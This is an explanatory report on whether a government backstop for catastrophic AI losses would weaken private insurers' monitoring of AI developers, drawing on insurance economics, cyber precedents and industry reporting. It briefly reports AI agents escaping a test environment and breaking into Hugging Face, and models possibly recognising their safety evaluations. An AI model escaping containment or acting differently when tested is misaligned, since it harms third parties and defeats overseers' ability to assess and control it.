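# Would a public backstop for AI losses crowd out private insurers' monitoring of developers?

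## What is a public AI backstop, and what could it crowd out?

A public backstop is a government promise, made before any loss, to pay part of the losses above a stated level. The United States and the United Kingdom both have one for terrorism, and some analysts now want one for artificial intelligence (AI). Private insurers would pay for everyday harm from AI systems, such as bad advice or a leaked customer file. Government would pay for the extreme losses that might follow if a leading model failed across thousands of businesses at once or helped someone carry out an attack.

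Besides paying claims, insurers decide whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what conditions. This is called underwriting. Some insurers also monitor the firms they cover, which in this report means inspecting and testing them and setting conditions on how safely they behave. They do this partly because insurance weakens a firm's own incentive to take care, since someone else will bear the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard.

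The worry about a public backstop is that it could make insurers less careful, as insurance can make firms less careful. An insurer that knows the government will pay for the worst outcomes has less reason to find out how likely they are. The hope is that insurers who now avoid AI's largest risks would cover them if the government paid for losses above a certain level, and would then start inspecting developers.

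### How cover for a large loss is stacked

Insurance for a large risk comes in layers, which insurers collectively call a tower. Suppose a developer (a company that builds AI models) buys a liability policy, which pays when it owes compensation to others. A fault in its model then causes $1 billion of damage, and the developer is liable for all of it.

The developer pays the first $100 million of the loss. Its policy has an attachment point, the loss at which a layer of cover starts to pay, of $100 million. The policy limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, is $900 million. Few insurers would want to risk that much on one customer, so this one has bought reinsurance, which is insurance for an insurer's own losses. The reinsurer covers the part of the loss between $200 million and $500 million. The public layer attaches at $500 million, and the government pays the rest. The insurer's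 retention, the part of the loss it still bears after reinsurance and the public layer have paid, is $100 million.

| Who pays | Slice of the loss | Payment on a $300 million loss | Payment on a $1 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | First $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Primary insurer | $100 million to $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Reinsurer | $200 million to $500 million | $100 million | $300 million |
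| Government | $500 million to $1 billion | Nothing | $500 million |

In this invented example, the insurer loses $100 million whether the damage is $200 million or $1 billion. For damage up to $500 million, private reinsurance alone caps the insurer's loss, but the reinsurer has its own money at stake and can press the insurer about whom it covers. Private insurers and reinsurers bear none of the damage above $500 million.

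Under the US terrorism programme, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets*, insurers bear deductibles and copayments, so they keep a share of the loss even when the federal government pays. The government may also tax policyholders afterwards to recover some of its money, which makes the public layer partly a loan. A government can either reimburse insurers in this way or add a layer on top of the private policy, promising to pay the liable firm or its victims once the private cover has run out. Without such a promise, the developer is left to pay for damage beyond the policy limit, and the people harmed bear whatever it cannot pay.

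### Why AI is a candidate

The case for a backstop rests on two features of AI risk, the simpler of which is the size of the potential losses. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) judge that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay. As a rule of thumb, they class losses above $50 billion as "societal-scale" risks that are nearly uninsurable in conventional private markets. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and the lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, though his co-authors include people from large insurers, AI developers and universities.

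For comparison, Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion worldwide, that of the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage at some tens of billions, and that of the coronavirus pandemic at roughly $16 trillion for the United States alone. These are losses to whole economies, not sums that insurers paid. Still, they suggest that a bad software accident of a familiar kind is near the limit of what private insurers could cover, and that a pandemic someone started with an AI model's help would be far beyond it. Trout and his co-authors concede that no institution can insure against human extinction.

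The other feature is that many businesses depend on few models. Insurance works by pooling losses that occur independently. If 1,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million loss in any year, the insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. When the losses are independent, the total will pass $200 million in fewer than two years in a thousand, so a modest reserve is enough. If instead all 1,000 businesses run on the same model and the only danger is a fault that hits every one of them, the expected cost is still $100 million a year. However, each year now has a 99 per cent chance of no losses and a 1 per cent chance of $10 billion in losses, which the insurer must be able to pay to honour its policies.

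Insurers call this accumulation risk, the risk that one event causes claims on many policies at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three model providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the think tank CSIS cites Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who says insurers cannot afford a single mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. The arithmetic above is the extreme case, because a real fault would probably spare the businesses that use the model for something else or check its output. How far real exposure falls short of that extreme is unknown, and in CSIS's view no insurer has yet priced that exposure credibly.

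### What a public layer could displace

Arguments about whether public insurance crowds out private insurance are usually about capital, meaning the private funds available to pay claims. In 2007 Congress considered a federal backstop for state programmes that insure homeowners against natural catastrophes. PropertyCasualty360's *Treasury Trashes Bill Creating Backstop for State Catastrophe Covers* (2007) recounts that a Treasury official told a House hearing the backstop would displace private markets and promote riskier behaviour, and the reinsurers' trade association predicted that it would crowd out private reinsurance. Both meant that private capital would have no customers if the government provided the same cover at a lower price.

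A public backstop could crowd out underwriting skill as well as private capital. Underwriting skill is the ability to tell a careful developer from a careless one and price coverage accordingly. For AI, that requires people who can test a model by attacking it and judge a company's safeguards, and an insurer will hire them only if their findings affect its profits.

A public backstop could also crowd out loss data. Each insurance claim leaves a record of what failed and how much it cost, and there are few such records for AI. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, which an airline owed after its chatbot invented a refund policy, to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the developer Anthropic. It attributes them all to a single kind of failure, which seems wrong, since a copyright settlement isn't a case of a chatbot inventing facts. But the losses vary so widely that an average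 would mean little at present.

The last is the set of safety conditions that insurers impose on developers. According to Trout, insurers' main tools are to require a safety standard before they grant cover, charge less for safer practice, audit the policyholder, and refuse a claim if the policyholder broke the contract.

A public backstop can displace private capital without reducing insurers' monitoring of developers. In the example above, private reinsurers might have been willing to cover losses between $500 million and $1 billion at a high price, and a free public layer would drive them out. Yet the primary insurer would still have its $100 million at risk and might go on testing the developer's models exactly as before. Conversely, insurers might keep all their capital in the market, making it look healthy on paper, but stop monitoring developers and charge them all the same rate, because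 someone else would now bear the losses that made monitoring worthwhile.

Actuarial Post's *Government’s evolving role in catastrophe insurance systems* distinguishes public reinsurance that supports private insurers from public cover that replaces them after they have largely withdrawn. Private carriers may still administer the second kind, but the money at risk is mostly someone else's, so they have little financial stake in choosing risks carefully.

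Public schemes can also help insurers understand risks. The US terrorism programme asks insurers to estimate their losses in set scenarios, such as a bomb in a shipping container that destroys much of a port. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes the same exercise for AI, arguing that it would generate data and build expertise about risks that have not yet materialised. A government could in principle take over some business from private capital and still leave insurers better informed.

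Insurers use skill, data and policy conditions to influence how AI developers behave. If public money replaces private money in the top layer of coverage, taxpayers bear a cost that investors might have borne, but victims are compensated either way and the developer's habits need not change. Capital matters indirectly, because it gives insurers a motive to monitor. Trout argues that pooling does little for rare and enormous losses, so an insurer with serious money at risk has to rely on modelling, monitoring and safeguards to keep them down. If he is right, an insurer with nothing at risk in the top layer has no commercial reason to study it.

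### Crowding out compared with what?

A public scheme crowds out private activity that would have taken place without it but does not take place with it. It crowds in private activity that takes place only because the scheme exists. Both terms compare what happens with what would have happened without the scheme, which nobody can observe.

The best-known estimates of crowding out come from health insurance. Cutler and Gruber (1996), in *Does Public Insurance Crowd out Private Insurance?*, studied the extension of Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes, to more pregnant women and children between 1987 and 1992. They estimated that about 50 per cent of the increase in Medicaid coverage was associated with a reduction in private coverage, largely because employees took up their employers' insurance less often. Such estimates are hard to compare. Relias Media's *Public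 programs crowd out private insurance* notes that researchers define crowding out differently, and that some have to model what coverage would have been without the programme.

The same logic applies to monitoring, with the added difficulty that nobody counts it the way statisticians count insured people. Suppose insurers test the models of two developers today and of five developers five years into a backstop. If they would have tested eight developers' models without the backstop, it has crowded out testing of three; if they would still have tested only two, it has crowded in testing of three. The observed increase from two to five is the same in both cases. Both effects can also occur together, when more insurers enter the market but each monitors developers less closely.

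How much a backstop could crowd out depends a good deal on what the private market would do without one. CSIS quotes the insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risk. If they are right, there would be plenty of private insurance for a backstop to displace.

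The rival view is that insurers stay out until government acts. CSIS finds this pattern in nuclear power, in British terrorism cover after the IRA bombings of 1992 and 1993, and in American terrorism cover after September 2001. By its account, insurers were willing to offer cover in each case only once the state had agreed to cover the largest losses. If AI followed the same pattern, there would be no private cover for extreme losses for a backstop to crowd out. But this history is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments stepped in each time and nobody learned whether private cover would have come back at a higher price a few years later.

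Cyber insurance, the precedent optimists cite, gives some support to both. It took roughly 20 years to mature, by CSIS's count, and now covers most types of incident. But exclusions remain common for large, correlated cyber events, according to an OECD report described in Insurance Business' *Uninsured disaster bill climbs while insurance capacity is tested*. A market can grow in the lower layers of coverage without covering the largest losses, and AI insurance may well do the same. Selling more insurance also doesn't necessarily lead to more monitoring. CSIS itself concludes that cyber insurers priced risk without disciplining it.

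CSIS nevertheless recommends that Congress prepare a backstop, with federal money covering losses beyond the industry's own capital rather than replacing that capital. It reasons that if the optimists are right, the backstop would never trigger and would cost nothing. That is true for the federal budget, but an unused backstop could still weaken monitoring, because insurers would be deciding whether to hire engineers and demand audits while the promise of federal money was in place. The US terrorism insurance programme had paid no claims when the Congressional Budget Office described it, yet Trout and colleagues point to evidence that it has produced moral hazard.

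Both baselines include some role for government. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the economist Tyler Cowen that once something is big enough the federal government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", whether or not that role is formal (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He also said that he neither expected nor wanted the government to write his company's insurance policies. Trout and his co-authors make a similar point, that government cannot credibly promise in advance to let a critical industry fail or leave disaster victims without relief. The result is charity hazard, the weaker incentive to insure or take care when people expect government to help after a disaster.

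Evidence from natural disasters suggests that the effect is real. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Van Doren (2022) cited a study by Paul Raschky and Manijeh Schwindt of 5,089 disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012, which found that past foreign aid reduced recipients' incentives to take protective measures. The size of the effect may be different for companies that train AI models because, unlike countries, they have shareholders who could lose everything in a rescue that saved the business.

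Unlike an unspoken rescue, an explicit backstop can have an attachment point, a premium and conditions. Trout and colleagues suggest that government could require security measures, transparency or payments in return for its promise. A backstop with such terms might make developers and their insurers more careful than they are now. But it might also make them less careful, because they still have some fear of going without a bailout when one is only likely, and a statute would remove that fear.

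## How closely do insurers watch AI developers today?

Insurers do little to monitor AI developers today. Most of the AI risk they carry comes from deployers, the businesses that use AI models, and is covered by policies that predate the technology. A smaller group of insurers sells policies specifically for AI and asks questions or runs tests before providing cover, but these checks mainly concern deployers' products. Developers have bought some specialist cover, but the amounts are tiny compared with their own funds. A backstop would therefore displace little existing monitoring of developers, though it could still prevent more from emerging.

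### Cover that insurers never priced

Leung (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, maps AI threats to three ways insurers may treat them: express cover, exclusion, or silent exposure. Cover is silent when a policy covers AI losses that it neither includes nor excludes by name. For example, a shop's general liability policy might pay if the shop's chatbot gave a customer advice that injured him, because the policy's drafters did not have chatbots in mind.

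Silent cover appears to be by far the largest of the three. The usual estimate is that it makes up more than 90 per cent of insurers' AI exposure, but news outlets credit this figure to different sources. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, credits the broker Aon. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times, credits the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance. Both may well mean the same estimate, since AIUC led the report by Trout and colleagues and three of the co-authors work for Aon. The co-authors' summary gives no percentage and describes only the "vast majority" of risk from AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) as silent.

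The exact share is doubtful because neither outlet explains the basis for the 90 per cent figure, and both firms stand to gain if businesses worry about gaps in their cover. PYMNTS notes that some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

There is better evidence that insurers seldom ask about AI. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re found that US general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks, according to Carrier Management (2026). In a mid-2025 survey quoted by CSIS, 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market reported that underwriters collect little data on AI use and cannot always tell whether a customer uses AI in its ordinary business. Yet in a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters believed that their policyholders manage AI risk adequately. In a separate survey,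 only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different questions and different people, so their results don't strictly conflict, but the underwriters can't have much information to support their confidence.

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, reached a similar conclusion by applying nine standard criteria of insurability to generative AI. It judged that AI failed three of them outright. CSIS gives two different lists of the three, but both include information asymmetry, meaning that the customer knows far more about its AI than the insurer can find out.

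All of this evidence is about deployers. An insurer that doesn't know whether its customer uses a chatbot won't know which company's model the chatbot runs on, let alone how that company tested it.

### Exclusions on file and exclusions in use

Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that many US insurers use. Its optional exclusion of generative AI from general liability cover took effect on 1 January 2026. A Verisk spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company was considering more exclusions, including one for AI agents.

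CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites April 2026 reporting by The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports 2,369 exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. The counts are compatible because insurers file state by state, and 60 insurers that each filed once in 49 states would produce 2,940 filings.

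An insurer can file an exclusion without using it. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, and according to CSIS it has no current plans to apply this one. A Bloomberg Law article advising policyholders describes the rollout so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and it will recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer insists on the exclusion. Brokers have an interest in keeping cover broad, but they also influence where clients buy it.

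A chart from the Geneva Association makes the retreat look further advanced than this. It sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of corporate policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, but many of those gaps have little to do with AI. Patent claims, for instance, have always needed a specialist policy, so the lack of cover for an AI patent dispute in a general liability policy doesn't show that insurers are retreating from AI.

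Where insurers exclude AI claims, the exclusion replaces monitoring. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed wording that would bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An insurer using that wording doesn't need to find out how a customer uses AI or whether the model's developer looks for dangerous behaviour, because it won't pay either way. Exclusions could still increase monitoring indirectly if they pushed businesses to buy specialist policies from insurers that do ask about these things, as National Law Review expects from the history of cyber insurance.

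### What the specialist insurers check

The specialist market is small. According to CSIS, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, while AIUC, Testudo and Armilla specialize in AI. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells a policy against errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million. CSIS reports that specialist products in general cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

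These insurers differ considerably in what they require before providing cover. Underwriters at Beazley, a Lloyd's insurer, ask structured questions about how a customer governs its AI and make the answers, which are self-reported, a condition of cover. Munich Re went further by evaluating an AI mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring the tool's performance. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often underwrite AI policies by running simulations to estimate how likely a system is to make errors, which amounts to a "de facto audit". The article doesn't specify which insurers do this or how demanding the simulations are.

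Such testing suits a tool with a narrow use. An insurer can run a mortgage screener on old applications and count its mistakes. A frontier model has many uses, and counting its mistakes on mortgage applications would not reveal the failures that would call for a backstop, such as help with a biological weapon.

According to Carrier Management, Lockton Re found that some new AI add-ons to existing policies serve only developers of "AI solutions" and not the companies that use AI models. These add-ons are weak evidence that insurers watch frontier developers, because the phrase seems to cover software firms in general, many of which build products on a model that someone else trained. An insurer that tests such a product learns how it performs in one setting, but does not inspect the frontier developer's safeguards, staff or security.

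The data behind these policies is also thin. CSIS cites a finding by Testudo, which compiles litigation figures, that the cumulative number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. That is hard to interpret without the starting number, which was presumably small. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more useful because it comes from a research institute with no insurance to sell and compares several kinds of record: AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and the policy forms that insurers file with state regulators. Misinformation dominated the incidents, whereas the lawsuits clustered around intellectual property.

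An insurer that learned about AI only from lawsuits would therefore get a distorted idea of what usually goes wrong. RAND also identifies five ways AI could cause accumulation losses across different types of insurance, a danger that no record of past claims yet captures. RAND's evidence on how insurers have responded comes from filed policy forms, so it would miss cover sold outside the filing system.

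### Why checks on deployers rarely reach developers

Insurers that monitor deployers might still discipline developers by pressing those customers to choose safer models. Policy wording and commercial contracts currently weaken that pressure.

Bloomberg Law reports that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model that the customer uses for its declared purpose, so the insurer must at least find out which model it is covering. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Read literally, this exclusion could rule out most frontier models.

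Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that arise when an upstream model provider fails. This is a sensible way to avoid paying thousands of claims at once, but an insurer that follows the advice has no financial stake in how careful the developer is. Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers work with model providers to track how policyholders use AI and whether their controls work. This arrangement has the developer help the insurer monitor deployers, but does not provide for monitoring the developer.

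Contracts have a similar effect. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other providers offer comparable terms. Under such a cap, if a deployer pays $1 million a year for a model and an error by the model costs it $20 million, the deployer can recover at most $1 million from the developer. Its insurer can generally recover no more than the deployer could, so an insurer that covers the full loss would bear at least $19 million of it.

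There are exceptions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against intellectual property claims. People outside the contract, such as the family of someone who died after using a chatbot, can also sue the developer directly. The developer's own insurance matters for those claims.

### The cover that developers hold

Developers have the usual corporate policies, including general liability and cyber insurance. The best-known specialist cover is OpenAI's. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* adds that OpenAI was considering insuring itself from roughly $60 billion of investors' money. The reported cover was about 0.5 per cent of that sum. Anthropic was already using its own funds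 towards its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported cover. These figures are more than a year old, and the cover may have grown since.

Sellers of AI insurance say that supply is short. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Aon's Kevin Kalinich has also complained that too little cover is available to frontier developers. Both men's firms profit from demand for AI insurance.

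Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October before its planned share sale, provides supporting evidence from a buyer of insurance. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review quotes another passage that calls the market for AI-specific insurance "nascent and evolving" and warns that Anthropic may fail to find cover for some liabilities. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the filing's summary of risks also says the company's "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient".

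Companies list every risk they can think of in filings like Anthropic's, partly so that investors can't later complain that nobody warned them, so the filing isn't a neutral survey of the insurance market. Still, Anthropic notably mentions a lack of expertise as well as capacity. A public backstop could supply the missing money, but it would improve underwriters' ability to judge frontier models only if it brought in insurers who then had to learn.

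The small size of the cover also limits what insurers can demand. If OpenAI's insurers had threatened to withdraw unless it changed its testing, the company could have set aside $300 million of its own money instead. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored captives, which are subsidiaries a company funds to insure itself. A developer with a captive in effect monitors itself, although if the captive buys reinsurance, the reinsurer may ask questions. Anthropic's bargaining position has since strengthened. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing $131 billion on hand. A $50 million policy is less than 0.05 per cent of that.

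Insurers may have more influence than those sums suggest. According to Hindustan Times, they sell specialist policies to the major AI companies partly as a way to reassure regulators and investors, since a policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and is willing to bear some of it. An insurer's public refusal to provide cover would then embarrass even a developer that could easily do without the money. Executives also care about directors' and officers' insurance, which protects them from personal liability. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances deny this cover over a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls. That would give executives a strong reason to fix problems, but perhaps also a reason to discourage staff from reporting them.

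It is also unclear whether a developer's existing insurance would pay for the kind of incident that worries people most. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, the victim's cyber policy may well pay for an attack like this, because such policies usually cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever gains it, and few cyber insurers have adopted AI exclusions. The operator of the agents is less likely to be covered. Its own cyber policy will not automatically cover an attack on somebody else, and its policy for professional errors will generally pay only if the company committed a wrongful act.

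If Stewarts is right, the victim's insurer is the most likely to pay, but the victim has no control over how the developer contains its agents. The developer's insurer could ask about containment, but it may have little incentive to do so if it expects not to pay.

### Who else inspects developers, and what could an insurer add?

Other outsiders are starting to look inside AI companies. thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators but will not slow development on its own. Sellers (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, that the company had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI.

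Government oversight is patchier. A coalition of state attorneys general opened an investigation into OpenAI in June 2026. States have also taken up AI legislation, including New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's SB 24-205, but CSIS expects such measures to supply few of the rules governing ordinary businesses' use of AI in 2027. It also finds no federal framework for evaluating how companies deploy AI. State insurance commissioners' guidance on AI covers its use by insurers, not by the firms they insure.

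An embedded evaluator would probably see more of a developer's work than any underwriter does. But evaluators don't lose money when they are wrong, and a developer that invites them in voluntarily can presumably ask them to leave. An insurer with enough at stake would have a financial reason to keep checking, could charge a careless developer more, and could compare developers if it covered several. These advantages are mostly theoretical at today's coverage limits.

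An insurer would not necessarily have better tests than the developer. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its models may be aware of its evaluations, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. An insurer with less access to the models would face the same problem. Tests also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, so an insurer that tested a developer's agents only at renewal would spend much of the year covering systems quite unlike those it had tested.

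The reporting on developers' insurance includes no case in which an insurer made a frontier developer change a safety practice. The brokers and insurers in the Hindustan Times article argue that insurance could police AI by requiring guardrails as a condition of cover, but the article gives no example, which people who sell AI insurance would have good reason to advertise. But developers and insurers negotiate in private, so a developer that tightened a safeguard to get cover might never have mentioned it.

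## Do insurers make the firms they cover safer?

A backstop that drove out insurers' monitoring would do little damage if that monitoring had never reduced harm. AI insurance is too new to show whether it does, but older insurance markets offer some evidence. Insurers have made some policyholders safer, mostly where they could observe behaviour and adjust premiums to match. In cyber insurance, the closest precedent for AI, they pushed many firms to adopt basic precautions but learned little about which firms were risky.

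### Insurers as private regulators

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for relying on insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that private insurers already do some of the work of safety regulators, sometimes better than the regulators do, because insurers collect more information about risk and face competition. On this view, insurance can reduce moral hazard rather than create it.

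The argument assumes that insurers profit from safety. Suppose a precaution costs a manufacturer $30,000 a year and cuts its expected claims by $50,000. An insurer could require the precaution and lower the premium by $40,000, leaving the manufacturer and the insurer each $10,000 better off. An insurer that finds many such precautions can undercut its rivals. It also has a motive to prevent accidents between renewals, since it has already collected the premium and keeps whatever it doesn't pay out.

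Ben-Shahar and Logue list seven tools that insurers use before a loss. Insurers charge careful customers less, leave customers to bear part of the loss, refuse to insure some customers, coach the ones they accept, write private safety codes, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter regulation. After a loss, they investigate the claim, help limit the damage, enforce exclusions and cancel the policies of customers who misled them. For example, according to a condensed version of the article from the Cato Institute, pollution insurers send engineers to examine landfills, and car insurers run an institute that rates how well vehicles withstand crashes.

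Insurers can do much less inspection if they can cancel policies after a loss. They can accept what applicants tell them and check closely only the few who later make a claim. A developer that had misdescribed its safeguards would then risk losing its cover when it needed the money. But this works only if the insurer asked the right questions at the start and can establish afterwards what the safeguards were.

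Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* sorts much the same activities into seven categories as a framework for research. Neither list shows how often insurers use these tools or whether accidents fall when they do.

### Safer than what?

In the main reply, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022) accept that insurers try to control moral hazard, but deny that this usually makes policyholders safer than they would be without insurance. Suppose an uninsured firm takes enough care to keep its expected harm at $10 million a year. After buying insurance, it takes less care and the figure rises to $14 million. Its insurer then starts inspecting the firm and brings the figure down to $11 million. The insurer has prevented $3 million in expected harm a year, but the public still faces $1 million more each year than if the firm had never bought a policy.

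This is a good objection to using insurance in place of regulation, but a weaker reason not to worry about a backstop, which might leave developers insured but unmonitored. In the example, expected harm would then rise from $11 million back to $14 million. As long as firms carry insurance, monitoring is worth having even if it only offsets moral hazard.

Insurers may not make the firms they cover safer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites examples from Abraham and Schwarcz of insurers that failed to coordinate with one another, charged too little to win market share, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout disagrees with them about whether a deductible counts as one of an insurer's tools. Abraham and Schwarcz regard it as the absence of insurance, since the firm is careful about the part of the loss it still bears. Trout thinks this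 is misleading because even a small deductible can change behaviour considerably.

US car insurance is a well-documented case of insurers making their customers safer. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) studied drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. According to Trout's summary, safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, but volunteers also became 30 per cent safer once they were monitored. The study is persuasive because it separates the effect of monitoring from the tendency of safer drivers to sign up. The evidence about firms is similar but less precise. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that workplaces became safer when insurers based employers' premiums on their past injury claims, especially at larger firms. In both cases, insurers had many accidents to learn from, but an insurer of frontier AI would not.

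Insurance for employers against claims by their staff, such as discrimination suits, has failed in the way Abraham and Schwarcz describe. Shauhin Talesh (2015) found that these insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than on running a healthy workplace. A liability insurer pays for lawsuits, not for harm as such, so it will choose the cheapest way to prevent lawsuits. For an AI developer, that might mean telling engineers not to put their worries in writing.

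Tom Baker and Sean Griffith (2006) found that insurers covering company directors also often did nothing that would meaningfully limit corporate misconduct. This casts doubt on David Sacks's suggestion that directors' insurance could punish executives who ignore safety problems.

### Trout's two-step test

Trout tries to explain why insurers make firms safer in some markets but not in others, starting with why firms don't already take enough care. A firm would take the right amount of care on its own if it understood its risks, expected to pay for all the harm it caused and faced no distorting pressure from rivals. Insurance could only make such a firm less careful. Insurers can therefore make firms safer only where at least one of these conditions fails and they are well placed to correct the failure.

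The standard example is a "judgment-proof" firm, one with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. A start-up with $50 million has no more to lose from a $10 billion accident than from a $50 million one. If the law makes the start-up insure the whole risk, it pays for that risk in advance through its premium, which it can lower by becoming safer. The other distortions Trout lists include competitive pressure, problems that firms could solve only by acting together, overconfidence, and the charity hazard created by an expected bailout.

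According to Trout, whether insurers have the means and the motive to correct the distortion depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market. Insurers put more effort into large commercial customers than into consumers, because inspecting millions of households costs too much. Specialist insurers tend to control moral hazard better than general ones. So do mutuals, which belong to their policyholders and so gain directly when losses fall. Insurers do badly with harms that emerge decades later, such as those from asbestos, because by then the firm responsible may no longer exist.

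Trout expects insurers to study rare, enormous losses most closely before they happen, because learning about them from claims would be too expensive. His examples of monitoring include inspections of nuclear plants.

Trout applies the first step to frontier AI and finds considerable potential for insurers to reduce catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the developer's customers. Safety research has high upfront costs, and rivals can copy much of what it discovers, so each developer does too little of it. Developers are also racing for market share. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of them all, but the company taking the risk would bear only part of that damage. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident, whereas insurers dislike uncertainty. Trout sees much less potential for insurers to reduce faults that harm a developer's own customers,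 who can take their business elsewhere.

Trout gives limited weight to the problem of developers being judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages they owe. He takes $20 billion as the most that commercial insurers could plausibly cover for one company, and notes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay losses of that size themselves. He placed Anthropic among the smaller start-ups, but its reported funds are now too large for that description. Developers might still be unable to pay for losses above $20 billion, but private insurers could do little about that.

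In the second step, Trout concludes that insurers are unlikely to realise this potential by default, and that government would have to require developers to buy a carefully designed form of catastrophe cover. Such a requirement could bring business to his employer, AIUC. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research, and Trout states that AIUC did not fund it. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with AIUC's co-founders, Dattani and Kvist, makes the case to a wider audience and compares AI insurance to the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia.

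The affiliation doesn't make the argument wrong, and a firm that sells AI insurance has no obvious reason to concede that the market will fail without intervention, unless the intervention would help the firm. The more serious weakness is that Trout's account of the distortions relies mainly on economic theory, and he doesn't try to estimate how much safer insurance would make developers. His test is also limited to accidents and offers little against people who deliberately use a model to cause harm.

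### What cyber insurers asked for

Cyber insurance is the best available test of these ideas on a new digital risk. It dates from the 1990s and grew quickly after 2002, when California passed the first US law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. As Schwarcz and Wolff recount in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), people who learned that a company had lost their data began to sue, and companies wanted cover for the legal bills. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the market grow. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and reward firms for using them, much as fire insurers encourage sprinklers.

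Insurers did set conditions. The best known is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on the user's phone, as well as a password. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that Allianz refused to insure an airport that lacked it for remote access and also had weak backups. The paper cites a survey by the security company Delinea in which 96 per cent of firms had bought at least one security product before an insurer would approve them. In a survey by another security company, Sophos, 76 per cent had invested more in their defences to apply for cover. Both companies sell the products that insurers ask for, and neither survey shows that the purchases prevented attacks. Still, insurers' demands very likely influenced what firms bought.

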